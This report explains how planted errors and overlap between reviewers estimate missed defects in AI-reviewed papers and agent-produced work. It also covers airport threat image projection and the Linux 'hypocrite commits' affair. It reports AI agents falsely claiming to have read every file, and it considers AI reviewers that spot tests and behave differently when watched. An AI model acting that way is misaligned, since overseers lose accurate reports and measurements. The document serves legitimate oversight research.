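Planted errors can be used to test reviewers as well as to estimate the total number of errors. Most such tests of AI reviewers have used scientific papers. In an early one, *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), Liu and Shah put one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found 7 of them. Tests in 2026 used between 100 and more than 3,000 planted errors. In most of these tests, several systems reviewed the same papers, so the results also show how well the overlap in the errors they found predicts the number missed.

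### How the detection rate depends on the planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each. The errors came from a list of 62 types, ranging from statistical mistakes to unjustified causal claims. Eleven systems reviewed the papers, some of them the same model with different settings, and a language model judged which comments identified a planted error. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the errors, while the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the eleven systems caught 93.

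Litvak planted these harder errors after discarding a first set that was too basic, on which general-purpose models quickly reached the top of the scale. Litvak made some of the harder errors by deleting text. One paper lost a statistical transformation that its meta-analysis required, and another lost the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

The 71% therefore depends partly on when Litvak stopped making the errors harder. A team that estimated a detection rate from the first set would have concluded that these models miss almost nothing.

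Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used one language model to plant errors in the equations and passages of 74 papers from eight fields, and a second to discard changes that looked like typos or weren't really errors. The two most expensive reviewing models were tested on only 24 of the papers. On those, the best combination of model and review program, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAIReview, found 71.6% of the planted errors. OpenAIReview is an open-source program that has a model read a paper one passage at a time while keeping a summary of what came before.

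When GPT-5.5 received the whole paper in a single prompt, it found 59.8% of the planted errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper model, found 55.8% with OpenAIReview and 31.0% without it. A detection rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, program and set of errors. The similarity between Litvak's 71% and the 71.6% that Nguyen and colleagues report is probably a coincidence.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found much lower rates. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 55 machine-learning manuscripts containing 145 planted errors and found 12.1% of them. Alharbi checked that each manuscript still contained the evidence against each error, so undetectable errors can't explain this result. Also instructing the models to compare the abstract's numbers with the results, and descriptions of figures with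 the figures, raised the rate to 22.2%.

The models reviewed each manuscript 72 times, with different prompts, author names and inputs. This produced more than 10,000 verdicts on whether a review had caught an error, but they covered only 145 errors. An obvious error is likely to be caught every time, so Alharbi's analysis treats all the verdicts on one error as a cluster. Counting them as separate tests would make an overall rate such as 12.1% look far more precise than it is. Errors in the same paper also have much in common. Nguyen and colleagues allow for this, and give a 95% range of 66% to 77% for their best combination.

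The lowest detection rate comes from a different kind of task. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check a table of information that a person had extracted from ten documents. They had planted 39 errors in it, including wrong dates, swapped rows and columns, and random sentences. The model found two, a wrong date and a random sentence. It confirmed many of the wrong entries and cited page numbers for them.

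Before planting these errors, Stewart-Evans and colleagues gave the model the original table, which a second person had checked. It proposed 53 changes, of which 12 were potentially useful. An organization that judged the model by how much feedback it gave would not have known that it could miss 37 of 39 errors. The test used a 2024 model, several documents at once and a deliberately simple method, so the 5% detection rate is a poor guide to current systems. Still, a page number in an AI review is not evidence that the model compared the entry with that page.

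Language models wrote many of the planted errors, which may make them easier for other language models to find. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters judged 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into papers and found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. The review systems in that study performed relatively poorly even with these possible clues. *SciReview* has experts plant the errors and excludes trivial ones. This should make the errors more realistic, but the detection rate then depends on what the experts consider trivial.

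### The errors that reviewers miss

The average rate conceals large differences between kinds of error. Nguyen and colleagues give these results for the 24 papers.

| Kind of error | GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview | GPT-5.5, single prompt | Reviewer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design or analysis | 85.2% | 67.0% | 35.4% |
| False claim | 83.3% | 67.0% | 28.1% |
| Faulty reasoning | 70.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
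| Local change to an equation | 47.3% | 45.8% | 18.8% |

GPT-5.5 had the most trouble finding errors such as reversed signs and wrong subscripts, even though a reader can often notice one within a single equation. Having it read passage by passage hardly helped. Detection also varied by field. GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview found 91.8% of the errors in econometrics papers but only 45.7% of those in computational complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science. A team that applied the overall rate of 71.6% to a paper full of proofs would probably underestimate the number of missed errors.

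The detection rates of Alharbi's two models also varied by type of error. When they read only the text, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims and 36% of the contradictory numbers, while Qwen2.5-VL found 28% and 1%. Neither found any of the reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising. Pixtral-Large had proposed the planted errors and also judged the reviews, which may have helped its score. A human check of 63 verdicts confirmed 92% of them, so biased judging is unlikely to explain such large gaps between the models.

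Small tests on code show a similar pattern. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five planted textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step too early, in every run. For bugs that required specialized knowledge, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, the reviewer questioned whether the input was sorted but accepted the method. With only five functions in each experiment, the percentages mean little, but the example shows that a reviewer can make the same mistake in five separate runs.

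The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan before it begins) and about having reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about them, which is plausible, but the test included no human reviewers.

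### Comparing the estimates with the known total

If AI reviewers missed errors independently, a few of them together would find almost everything. Nguyen and colleagues ran six models with OpenAIReview. On the same 24 papers, they found 71.6%, 68.1%, 55.8%, 52.6%, 45.4% and 33.0% of the errors. (The study leaves out runs that did not finish scoring, so a few errors may be missing from some of the rates.) The share that all six would miss independently is

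0.284 × 0.319 × 0.442 × 0.474 × 0.546 × 0.670 = 0.007.

They should therefore have found about 99.3% between them. They found 83.3%, so they missed 16.7%, about 24 times the share that independence predicts. The same calculation for Litvak's eleven systems gives a 1.5% chance of even one error that all of them missed, but there were seven.

Some of the planted errors that every model missed may be faults in the benchmark. One of the researchers checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not to be errors. The doubtful cases probably don't explain all the shared misses, although they make up 17.5% of the sample and every model missed 16.7% of the planted errors. False claims had the most doubtful cases in the check, 3 out of 10, and GPT-5.5 found 83% of the false claims. If it never flagged a doubtful one, it could not have found much more than 70%. Ten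 is a small sample, but the result suggests that reviewers do flag some doubtful cases. If the shared misses included all of the 5% that weren't errors, every model would still have missed the same 12% or so of the rest.

A team that did not know the total number of errors would have to estimate it from what the AI models found. The Mt model, which treats all errors as equally easy to find, estimates a total of 83.4 for every 100 errors in the 24 papers. The team would think the six AI models had missed about one error in a thousand, when they had missed one in six. For Litvak's 100 errors, the estimate is 93, which implies that none were missed, although seven were.

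These estimates are only 17% and 7% below the total, which is better than most of the NASA results with two or three reviewers. This is partly because more reviewers find a larger share of the errors. But adding reviewers also pushes the model's estimate of the remaining errors toward zero. The model assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. If that were true, six reviewers would miss hardly any, so the estimated total is barely higher than the number found. Estimators that allow for unequal difficulty might do better, but they require the number of systems that found each error.

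The published totals limit how high the Lincoln-Petersen estimate can be for a pair of models. Out of every 100 errors, GPT-5.5 found 71.6, Claude Opus 4.7 found 68.1, and all six models combined found 83.3. The pair can't have found more than the combined total, so both models must have found at least 71.6 + 68.1 − 83.3 = 56.4 of the same errors. Their estimate is at most 71.6 × 68.1 / 56.4, or 86.5, which is below the true total of 100. By the same reasoning, six of the fifteen pairs must give an estimate that is too low.

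| Pair of models | Smallest possible overlap | Highest possible estimate (true total 100) | Highest possible estimate of the number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4 | 86.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.1 | 90.6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.1-Fast | 40.9 | 92.1 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6 | 93.6 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok-4.1-Fast | 37.4 | 95.8 | 12.5 |
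| GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33.7 | 96.5 | 13.2 |

Each of these pairs actually missed at least 16.7 errors. The real estimates are probably lower than the highest the table allows, since the overlap is this small only if the other four models found none of the errors the pair missed. For the remaining nine pairs, the totals allow estimates above or below 100. In Litvak's test, the totals also allow any estimate from 71 to 102 for the two versions of GPT-5.5.

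Using the same model twice would be worse. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times, and the extra runs revealed no further planted errors, although different settings might have changed this. If everything on the second list is also on the first, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate equals the length of the first list. For GPT-5.5 the estimate would be 71, which implies that no errors remain when 29 do. By contrast, repeated runs kept producing new findings in the bug searches by Paina and colleagues, but those searches covered whole software projects and their findings included false alarms.

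Weak reviewers find too few of the same errors for a useful estimate. Given only the text and no special instruction, Alharbi's models found 11% and 18% of the 145 errors, or about 16 and 26. If the models worked independently, they would have about three errors in common, which gives an estimate of 139 errors in total. One more shared error would lower the estimate to 104, and one fewer would raise it to 208.

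### Comments that match no planted error

A high detection rate does not show that a reviewer's comments are right. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 planted errors, about one for every eleven comments. Reviewer3 made 125 comments and caught 30, about one for every four. Systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. The comments that did not match a planted error could be about real errors in the original papers or false alarms, and Litvak did not check.

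Pooling the systems increases this burden. A team that wanted the 93% detection rate would have to sort through the eleven systems' 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, although many must be duplicates.

Nguyen and colleagues did not measure false alarms in their benchmark either, but they collected votes from people who used OpenAIReview on their own papers. The users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A language model sorted the disliked comments by likely reason and classed 38.5% as false positives, the largest group. These votes don't give a false-alarm rate, because users voted on only 2.5% of the comments and may have voted mostly on those that especially pleased or annoyed them.

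### Scaling up the errors found in real papers

Litvak planted errors from across the list of types, but some types may be much more common than others in real papers. To estimate how common each type is, Litvak suggests running the best reviewers on a random sample of papers, sorting the errors they find by type, and dividing each count by the detection rate for planted errors of that type. This applies the planting formula to each type separately.

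Projects that count real errors could supply the starting numbers, which the proposed correction would then adjust for the mistakes that the checker missed. For example, *To Err Is Human* (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, in published AI papers, then ran the same model again to remove false positives.

In an invented example, reviewers find 60 statistical errors and 4 missing disclosures in a sample of papers. They also catch 75% of the planted statistical errors and 10% of the planted disclosure omissions, so the estimated totals are 80 and 40. By these estimates, missing disclosures are half as common as statistical errors, although the reviewers found only a fifteenth as many.

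But the second estimate is fragile. If the 10% came from finding one planted omission out of ten, finding one more would cut the estimated total from 40 to 20. Litvak's set is too small for this calculation, because 100 errors across 62 types average fewer than two per type. With two planted errors of a type, the measured rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Another reason the proposal probably won't work yet, according to Litvak, is that some types of error go undetected by every system. The detection rate for those types is zero, so the correction would divide by zero. Reviewers would also find none of these errors in real papers, so there would be nothing to scale up.

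A team could avoid the zero by putting all omissions in one class, since reviewers do find some of them. But the estimate would then be right only if the proportion of unfindable omissions were the same among the planted ones as among the real ones, and the reviews can't show what it is among the real ones.

### People reviewing AI output

All these tests measure AI reviewers. An organization whose staff check the work of AI agents would find it more useful to know what share of planted errors people catch in AI-produced work. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured this share, though some may exist.

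Shah's team has already put intentional errors into three papers to see whether reviewers at leading AI conferences would notice them, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2025). One paper had a blatant error and another had a less apparent one. Researchers could also plant errors in reports or code from an AI agent.

The closest test used advice that people wrongly believed came from an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

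The wrong suggestions were in effect planted errors, and the radiologists accepted many that they probably wouldn't have made on their own. But they were rating images with a suggestion in view, which is different from searching a long document for mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* mentions a similar result from a simulated diagnostic study, in which wrong AI advice made the 223 health professionals less accurate than they were with no advice.

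Other studies look at real errors in AI output, which are harder to count than planted ones. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote notes with the help of 50 AI drafts. An audit of the drafts found one fabrication, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it and the least experienced left it in, which gives a detection rate of 83% based on a single error.

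*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists overseeing a language model usually identified its hallucinations. The study's general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses. That figure excludes any hallucinations they missed, so a detection rate based on it would tend to be too high.

Omissions may be hard for people too. *For the record*, a review of AI-generated clinical notes, points out that a reader has to notice that something is missing instead of correcting something on the page. The audit of emergency notes also found six omissions in the AI drafts. When the same physicians wrote notes for those cases without AI, they left out the same item 58% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing items were not very important. It also means that a physician comparing the draft with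 what they would have written would often have missed the gap.

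## Using the estimates on agent-produced work

An organization whose AI agents write code, reports or data can plant defects in some of the work and give some of it to a second reviewer. Both methods are worth using because they tend to go wrong for different reasons. A brief search of research preprints, which did not cover company reports or the press, found no organization that routinely applies either estimate to agents' work. In the closest case, Calboreanu applied Chapman's formula to a single draft, without a real second reviewer. The procedure below therefore combines steps that people have tested separately, mostly on other kinds of work.

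An AI reviewer can miss most defects even when most of its comments are useful, so its misses need to be measured separately. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects.

### The procedure

An item here is any piece of work that gets its own review, such as a code change, a report or a table of data. The first reviewer, a person or a model, examines every item as usual. The team then adds these steps:

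1. Define what counts as a defect, and divide defects into classes that reviewers probably find at different rates.
2. Pick some items at random, copy them and plant one defect in each copy. Record its class and position before the review starts.
3. Pick other items at random and have a second reviewer examine them without seeing the first review.
4. Have someone who reviewed none of these items strike out false alarms and match the two lists, using the same written rules every time.
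5. Estimate the number of missed defects in each class, once from the planted defects and once from the overlap.
6. Correct the real defects in the original items and delete the copies.
7. Audit a random sample of the items that passed, and report all the results as ranges.

The classes matter because detection rates can differ widely between them. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), a language model with one general prompt found 11 of 27 planted defects, or 41%. It found 5 of 6 mistakes in naming reporting frameworks but only 1 of 9 breaches of style conventions. Automatic checks based on fixed rules found all 27 defects and raised no false alarms on clean inputs. When a rule can detect a class of defects, running it on every item makes more sense than estimating how many a reviewer misses.

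*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a test of coding agents, shows how to keep a reliable record of planted defects. The researchers planted defects in 25 of 30 proposed code changes. Before submitting each defective change, they wrote an automatic check for the defect and confirmed that the check detected it in the changed code but not in the original. They left the other five changes correct. A team needs some correct changes in its test, because otherwise a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

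In the matching step, *When Does a Second Model Help?* counted each known error at most once per review, so a reviewer could not score twice by describing one error in two ways. If a model judges the reports, the team should use the same model each time, because *CR-Bench-v2* found that AI judges differ in calibration. A change of judge could therefore look like a change in the reviewers.

### A worked example

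Suppose agents produce 2,000 code changes in a month (the numbers in this example are invented). The team plants one defect in each of 80 changes and gives another 200 changes to a second reviewer. Across all 2,000 changes, the first reviewer finds 320 real logic errors and 60 real omissions.

| | Logic errors | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Real defects the first reviewer found | 320 | 60 |
| Planted defects the first reviewer found | 32 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
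| Estimated number missed, from planting | 80 (38 to 170) | 90 (48 to 168) |
| Second reviewer's defects that the first also found | 27 of 30 | 3 of 5 |
| Estimated number missed, from the overlap | 36 (12 to 110) | 40 (8 to 200) |

The ranges come from the 95% Wilson interval for each detection rate, so they are somewhat too narrow.

The planted defects give an estimate of 170 defects missed by the first reviewer in all, while the overlap between the two reviewers' findings gives 76. The difference could be chance, since the estimates' ranges overlap. It could also mean that the reviewers overlook the same defects, which would make 76 too low, or that the planted defects are harder to find than the real ones, which would make 170 too high. Averaging the estimates would hide this uncertainty, so it is fairer to say that the review probably missed between 80 and 170 defects, and possibly many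 more.

### Adding up items with few defects

The documents in the NASA experiments had 15 to 30 known defects each. A small code change may have one defect or none, so the team can't make a useful estimate for each item. If an item has one defect and at least one reviewer finds it, Chapman's formula gives a total of one. If both reviewers miss it, the formula gives zero. Adding these results over hundreds of such items therefore gives only the number of defects the reviewers found and leaves out any that both missed.

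The team should add up the counts across all items, then apply the formula once. Suppose reviewer A finds 36 defects in 200 items, reviewer B finds 30, and 18 are on both lists. The estimated total is 36 × 30 / 18 = 60, or 0.3 defects per item. If no item had more than one defect, adding up a separate Chapman estimate for each item would have given 48.

Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, analysed this problem for factory inspections. They assume that the number of defects per item follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. When the inspectors' finds can be matched, they show that adding up the counts loses no information. If λ is the average number of defects per item, M the number of items, and p and q the two detection rates, the standard error of the estimated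 λ is about

√[(λ/M) × (1 + (1/p − 1) × (1/q − 1))].

In the example, p is 60% and q is 50%, so the standard error is 0.05. The 95% range is about 0.2 to 0.4 defects per item, or 200 to 400 defects in 1,000 similar items. This range allows for luck in both which items the team sampled and what the reviewers noticed.

Gadrich and Katriel's main result is a method for cases in which nobody can match the two lists. An item with more defects than usual should give both inspectors more to find, so their counts should rise and fall together from item to item. The simplest version of the estimate is

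λ = (A's average count × B's average count) / covariance of the two counts.

With ten defects per item, detection rates of 40% and 70%, and 200 items, the standard error of this estimate is about 1.6 defects per item. A more complicated maximum-likelihood version reduces it to 0.9. With matching, the formula above gives about 0.3 (Gadrich and Katriel's example gives 0.2).

Skipping matching loses much less precision when items have few defects. At 0.3 defects per item, the standard error is about 0.07 for the simple version and 0.05 with matching. The simple version could therefore appeal to a team with thousands of AI comments to compare, but it attributes all of the shared variation in the counts to a Poisson distribution. If some tasks are more error-prone than others, the covariance rises and the estimate falls. For instance, if the variance of the number of defects per item is twice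 the mean, the estimate will be half the true value. Matching avoids this particular error because it doesn't use the variation between items.

Both methods give estimates that are too low if some defects are harder for both reviewers to find. Pooling can cause this problem if both reviewers read short items closely and skim long ones, so pooling items of similar length and type is safer.

### When the agent or the reviewer changes

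In a classical inspection, the document stays the same until everyone has read it. An agent may revise its work within minutes of the first comment, so the team has to save the original version and give it to both reviewers. The revised version is effectively a new item because it may contain new defects.

A new version of the agent's model can change both the number of defects and how visible they are. Suppose the old agent makes 300 defects a month and reviewers find 80% of them, or 240. The new agent makes 360, but they look more plausible and reviewers find only 60%, or 216. The number found has fallen by a tenth, which looks like an improvement, while the number missed has risen from 60 to 144. (These numbers are invented.)

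When the agent's model changes, the team should start a new set of records and plant defects based on the new agent's mistakes. It can also keep a fixed set of older planted defects and retest an AI reviewer on them, provided the reviewer retains nothing between runs. If the reviewer still finds 80% of the old set but only 60% of the new one, the lower rate is probably due to harder defects rather than a worse reviewer. This comparison won't work for human reviewers, because they would remember the old set.

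Until the new records are large enough, the team has to start from a guess. Kläs, Nakao and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness*, warn against taking detection rates from the literature. They counted over 100 factors there that affect the number of defects or the share found. For requirements reviews of space software, they asked experts how much the most important factors mattered and combined the answers with data from past projects. Their predictions were off by 30% on average, compared with 77% for the best model that used only data. Expert judgment could help a team choose initial detection rates, but experts may have little experience with a newly released model.

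The author and the reviewer may also be the same model. If the agent misread a requirement, a reviewer based on the same model may misread it the same way and approve the result. Planted defects won't reveal this unless they include mistakes that the model makes and then misses in review. A second reviewer based on the same model would probably miss the same errors, so a different model or a person is a better choice.

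An AI reviewer also may not have read everything it claims to have read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents' reports with records of the files they opened. One agent said it had read all 221 modules of a program, not a sample, but it had never opened 46 of the files, including one that contained a planted defect. In another test, Claude Fable 5 claimed to have read about 100 files in full, but it had opened 78 of them and read 48% of the lines. It missed the only planted defect, which was in one of the 22 files it hadn't opened.

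If two AI reviewers skip the same files, the defects there can't affect the overlap between their findings. The team should check the log of what each reviewer opened and count unopened files as unreviewed. It should also plant defects at random positions, because planting them only in the most important files would make the detection rate look too high.

### How many planted defects are enough

To notice when its reviews get worse, a team has to compare detection rates from different periods. With about 80 planted defects in each period, the team has an 80% chance (the power of the test) of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 60%. If the rate has not changed, there is a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it has. Smaller changes require many more planted defects.

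| Fall in the detection rate | Planted defects needed in each period |
|---|---|
| From 80% to 50% | about 40 |
| From 80% to 60% | about 80 |
| From 80% to 70% | about 290 |

These numbers apply to each class the team wants to monitor separately. In the worked example, 40 planted logic errors are enough to detect a fall from 80% to 50%, but not a much smaller one. A team that can plant only 20 defects a week could compare month-long periods instead, but it would notice problems later.

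The calculation also assumes that the results are independent, which is why the procedure puts one defect in each item. Ten defects in one document share the same topic and the same reviewer on the same day. If each document contains c planted defects and their results have a correlation of r, the team should multiply the number needed by

1 + (c − 1) × r.

With ten defects per document and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so 80 becomes about 150.

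Running an AI reviewer again on the same item doesn't solve the problem. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested arrangements for AI code review on eight cases, with three runs of each. When Kwon grouped the results by case, much as Alharbi grouped verdicts by error, none of the comparisons showed a clear difference, and an apparent result about planted defects disappeared.

### Checking work that has already passed

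Both estimates depend on assumptions that the review itself can't test. A random audit is a more direct check. The team picks items at random from those that passed review and examines them much more closely, for example by running the code on difficult cases or checking every figure in a report against its source.

Suppose the team audits 50 passed items and finds missed defects in 4. The estimated share of passed items with missed defects is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 19%. For the 2,000 code changes in the worked example, that is about 160 changes, with a range of roughly 60 to 380. The team can't tell from this audit whether 76 or 170 missed defects is closer to the truth, but the result suggests that the first review missed more than a handful. If the team had audited 200 items and found missed defects in 16, the interval would have been about 5% to 13%.

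The audit doesn't depend on planted defects resembling real ones or on two reviewers having different blind spots. It can also find kinds of defects that nobody thought to plant. But if the auditors miss some defects, the 8% estimate is too low. If they notice only 80% of the faulty items, for instance, the true share is about 10%. Auditors who rely on the same AI model as the first reviewer may miss far more than 20% of the faulty items.

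Finding no missed defects in 50 items is still consistent with a rate of up to about 7%, the upper end of the 95% interval. Kwon checked 178 claims of one kind and found no errors. The usual calculation then gives an upper limit of about 2%, but Kwon did not treat this as a limit on the actual error rate, because the calculation requires independent trials and a complete check of every claim.

Waiting for defects to escape takes less work than an audit, since users and later checks find them. The results also concern real failures. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used an algorithm to trace later bugs back to the code changes that introduced them. In every quarter of the projects' development, a smaller share of the agents' changes than of people's introduced such bugs, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter.

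That result is encouraging for agents, but it counts only bugs that somebody found and that the algorithm could trace. If the agents' changes were newer or affected less-used parts of the programs, fewer of their bugs would have surfaced. An audit gives each item the same chance of selection and produces results within days. Escaped defects may take months to appear, and by then the organization may have replaced the agent.

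Escaped defects are still a useful test of earlier estimates. If a team estimated that 76 defects remained and users have already reported 100, the estimate was too low. If users have reported only 20, the estimate may have been right, because the others may not have surfaced yet.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have used planted tests in routine bag screening for many years. A system called threat image projection adds pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives to X-ray images of passengers' bags, usually to 1% to 4% of them. Screeners, the officers who examine the images, press a button when they suspect a threat. The system records whether they noticed the planted image and immediately shows them the result. If they noticed it, the system removes it and they must examine the bag again in case it also contains a real threat.

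The planted images also help keep people alert, as the artificial events on radar screens do, so a detection rate measured with frequent planted threats may be higher than it would be without them. If an organization plants defects for one month and then stops, the measured rate may no longer apply.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of results from one European airport, with about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners, to find out how many images it takes to distinguish good screeners from poor ones. About 100 per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. If the scores have consequences for individuals, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images per screener. A team that plants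 80 defects a month can therefore monitor its reviews as a whole, but 80 is far too few to judge each reviewer.

The number needed for a reliability of 0.7 also rose during the study, from 93 images to 189. The average detection rate had approached and then passed 90%, leaving less room for differences between screeners. The screeners may have improved or become familiar with the images, which came from two libraries of about 1,000 each. The airport said it replaced at least 10% of the images every year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy images when the average detection rate gets close to 90%.

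The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who detected more planted images also did better in these tests, so the planted images measure something relevant. But the detection rate was lower in the covert tests, at 79%. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against expecting a screener who detects 90% of planted images to detect 90% of real threats. Planted defects may likewise be more useful for comparing the quality of reviews from month to month than for estimating how many defects the reviews missed.

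One reason for the difference may be that some planted images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, screeners rated a sample of these images and judged that 34% contained visible artifacts or showed unrealistic situations. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), by the same researchers, then tested 83 other screeners on 600 images. Threats were easier to detect when they lay at an odd angle to the objects around them, but not when they seemed to pass through a solid object.

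The odd angles occurred in about one image in six. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that removing them would raise the share of planted threats that screeners missed from 11.7% to 12.8%. That change is too small to make the tests useless. The artifacts were much less common in packed bags than among loose items in a tray, so defects planted in complicated code or text might be less conspicuous too.

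Test results can also depend on who runs the tests. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, US screeners did much better in covert tests run by local staff of the Transportation Security Administration than in those run by outside contractors. Local staff may have made the tests easier or less of a surprise. Missing data could also distort the overall results, and GAO (2016), the US government's auditor, recommended that the agency make sure every airport submitted its complete results for planted images. In an organization that uses agents, people should not plant the defects used to measure their own performance, and those who do plant them should publish the results for bad months as well as good ones.

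### The risks of planting defects in live work

A planted defect in a program or report can reach users, unlike a planted image, which exists only on a screen. In 2010, Slovak police hid explosives in a passenger's luggage to test sniffer dogs. According to The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors*, a dog found them, but its handler had removed only one of the two batches when he was called to another job. He forgot to return for the second, and the passenger flew to Dublin with it.

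Planting defects in copies makes such mistakes less likely. The team should also block the release of any file on its list of planted defects until an automatic check confirms that the defect is gone. Another agent might read an altered copy and repeat the defect in other work, so the copies have to be kept where other agents can't use them as a source.

Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted defects by their wording, the file's edit time, or the kinds of mistakes the planter prefers. If an AI reviewer uses these clues to recognize a test, it might search more carefully than usual, and the team would overestimate its detection rate in ordinary work. To check for such clues, the team could mix planted defects with real ones from earlier reviews and ask a person or another model to tell them apart. If that person or model does clearly better than guessing, the planted defects are too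 distinctive. The team can also compare logs to see whether the AI reviewer opens more files or spends longer on items with planted defects. Neither check can prove that the reviewer behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary work.

Planting defects without permission can also damage trust. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, would notice deliberately faulty code changes, which the researchers called "hypocrite commits". *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Machek, 2021) quotes a timeline of five emails that the researchers sent under false identities. In April 2021, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the stable version of the kernel, banned the entire university from contributing (Tom's Hardware, *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*).

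The developers then had to recheck the university's earlier contributions. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the Linux Foundation's advisory board thanked 85 people for this work. The board found that none of the deliberately faulty code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. The harm was wasted time and suspicion that spread to honest work. Machek pointed out that the university had deceived nobody in 2021, yet a late April message still described commits from its addresses as submitted in bad faith.

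The researchers' department at the University of Minnesota apologized for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed" in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The advisory board recommended that the university review its patches internally before submitting them, and planned a guide for researchers who work with kernel developers.

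Some of LWN's readers thought the reaction was excessive, and one compared the experiment to the fake phishing emails employers send their staff. Another replied that a senior person authorizes those emails and that employees have usually agreed to some monitoring. The kernel developers had not agreed to be tested, and the researchers had no authority over the project. An organization that plants defects in its own agents' work is in a better position if it tells its reviewers in advance. It can tell them without revealing which items contain planted defects, just as the airport screeners knew about the planted images but not when one would appear.
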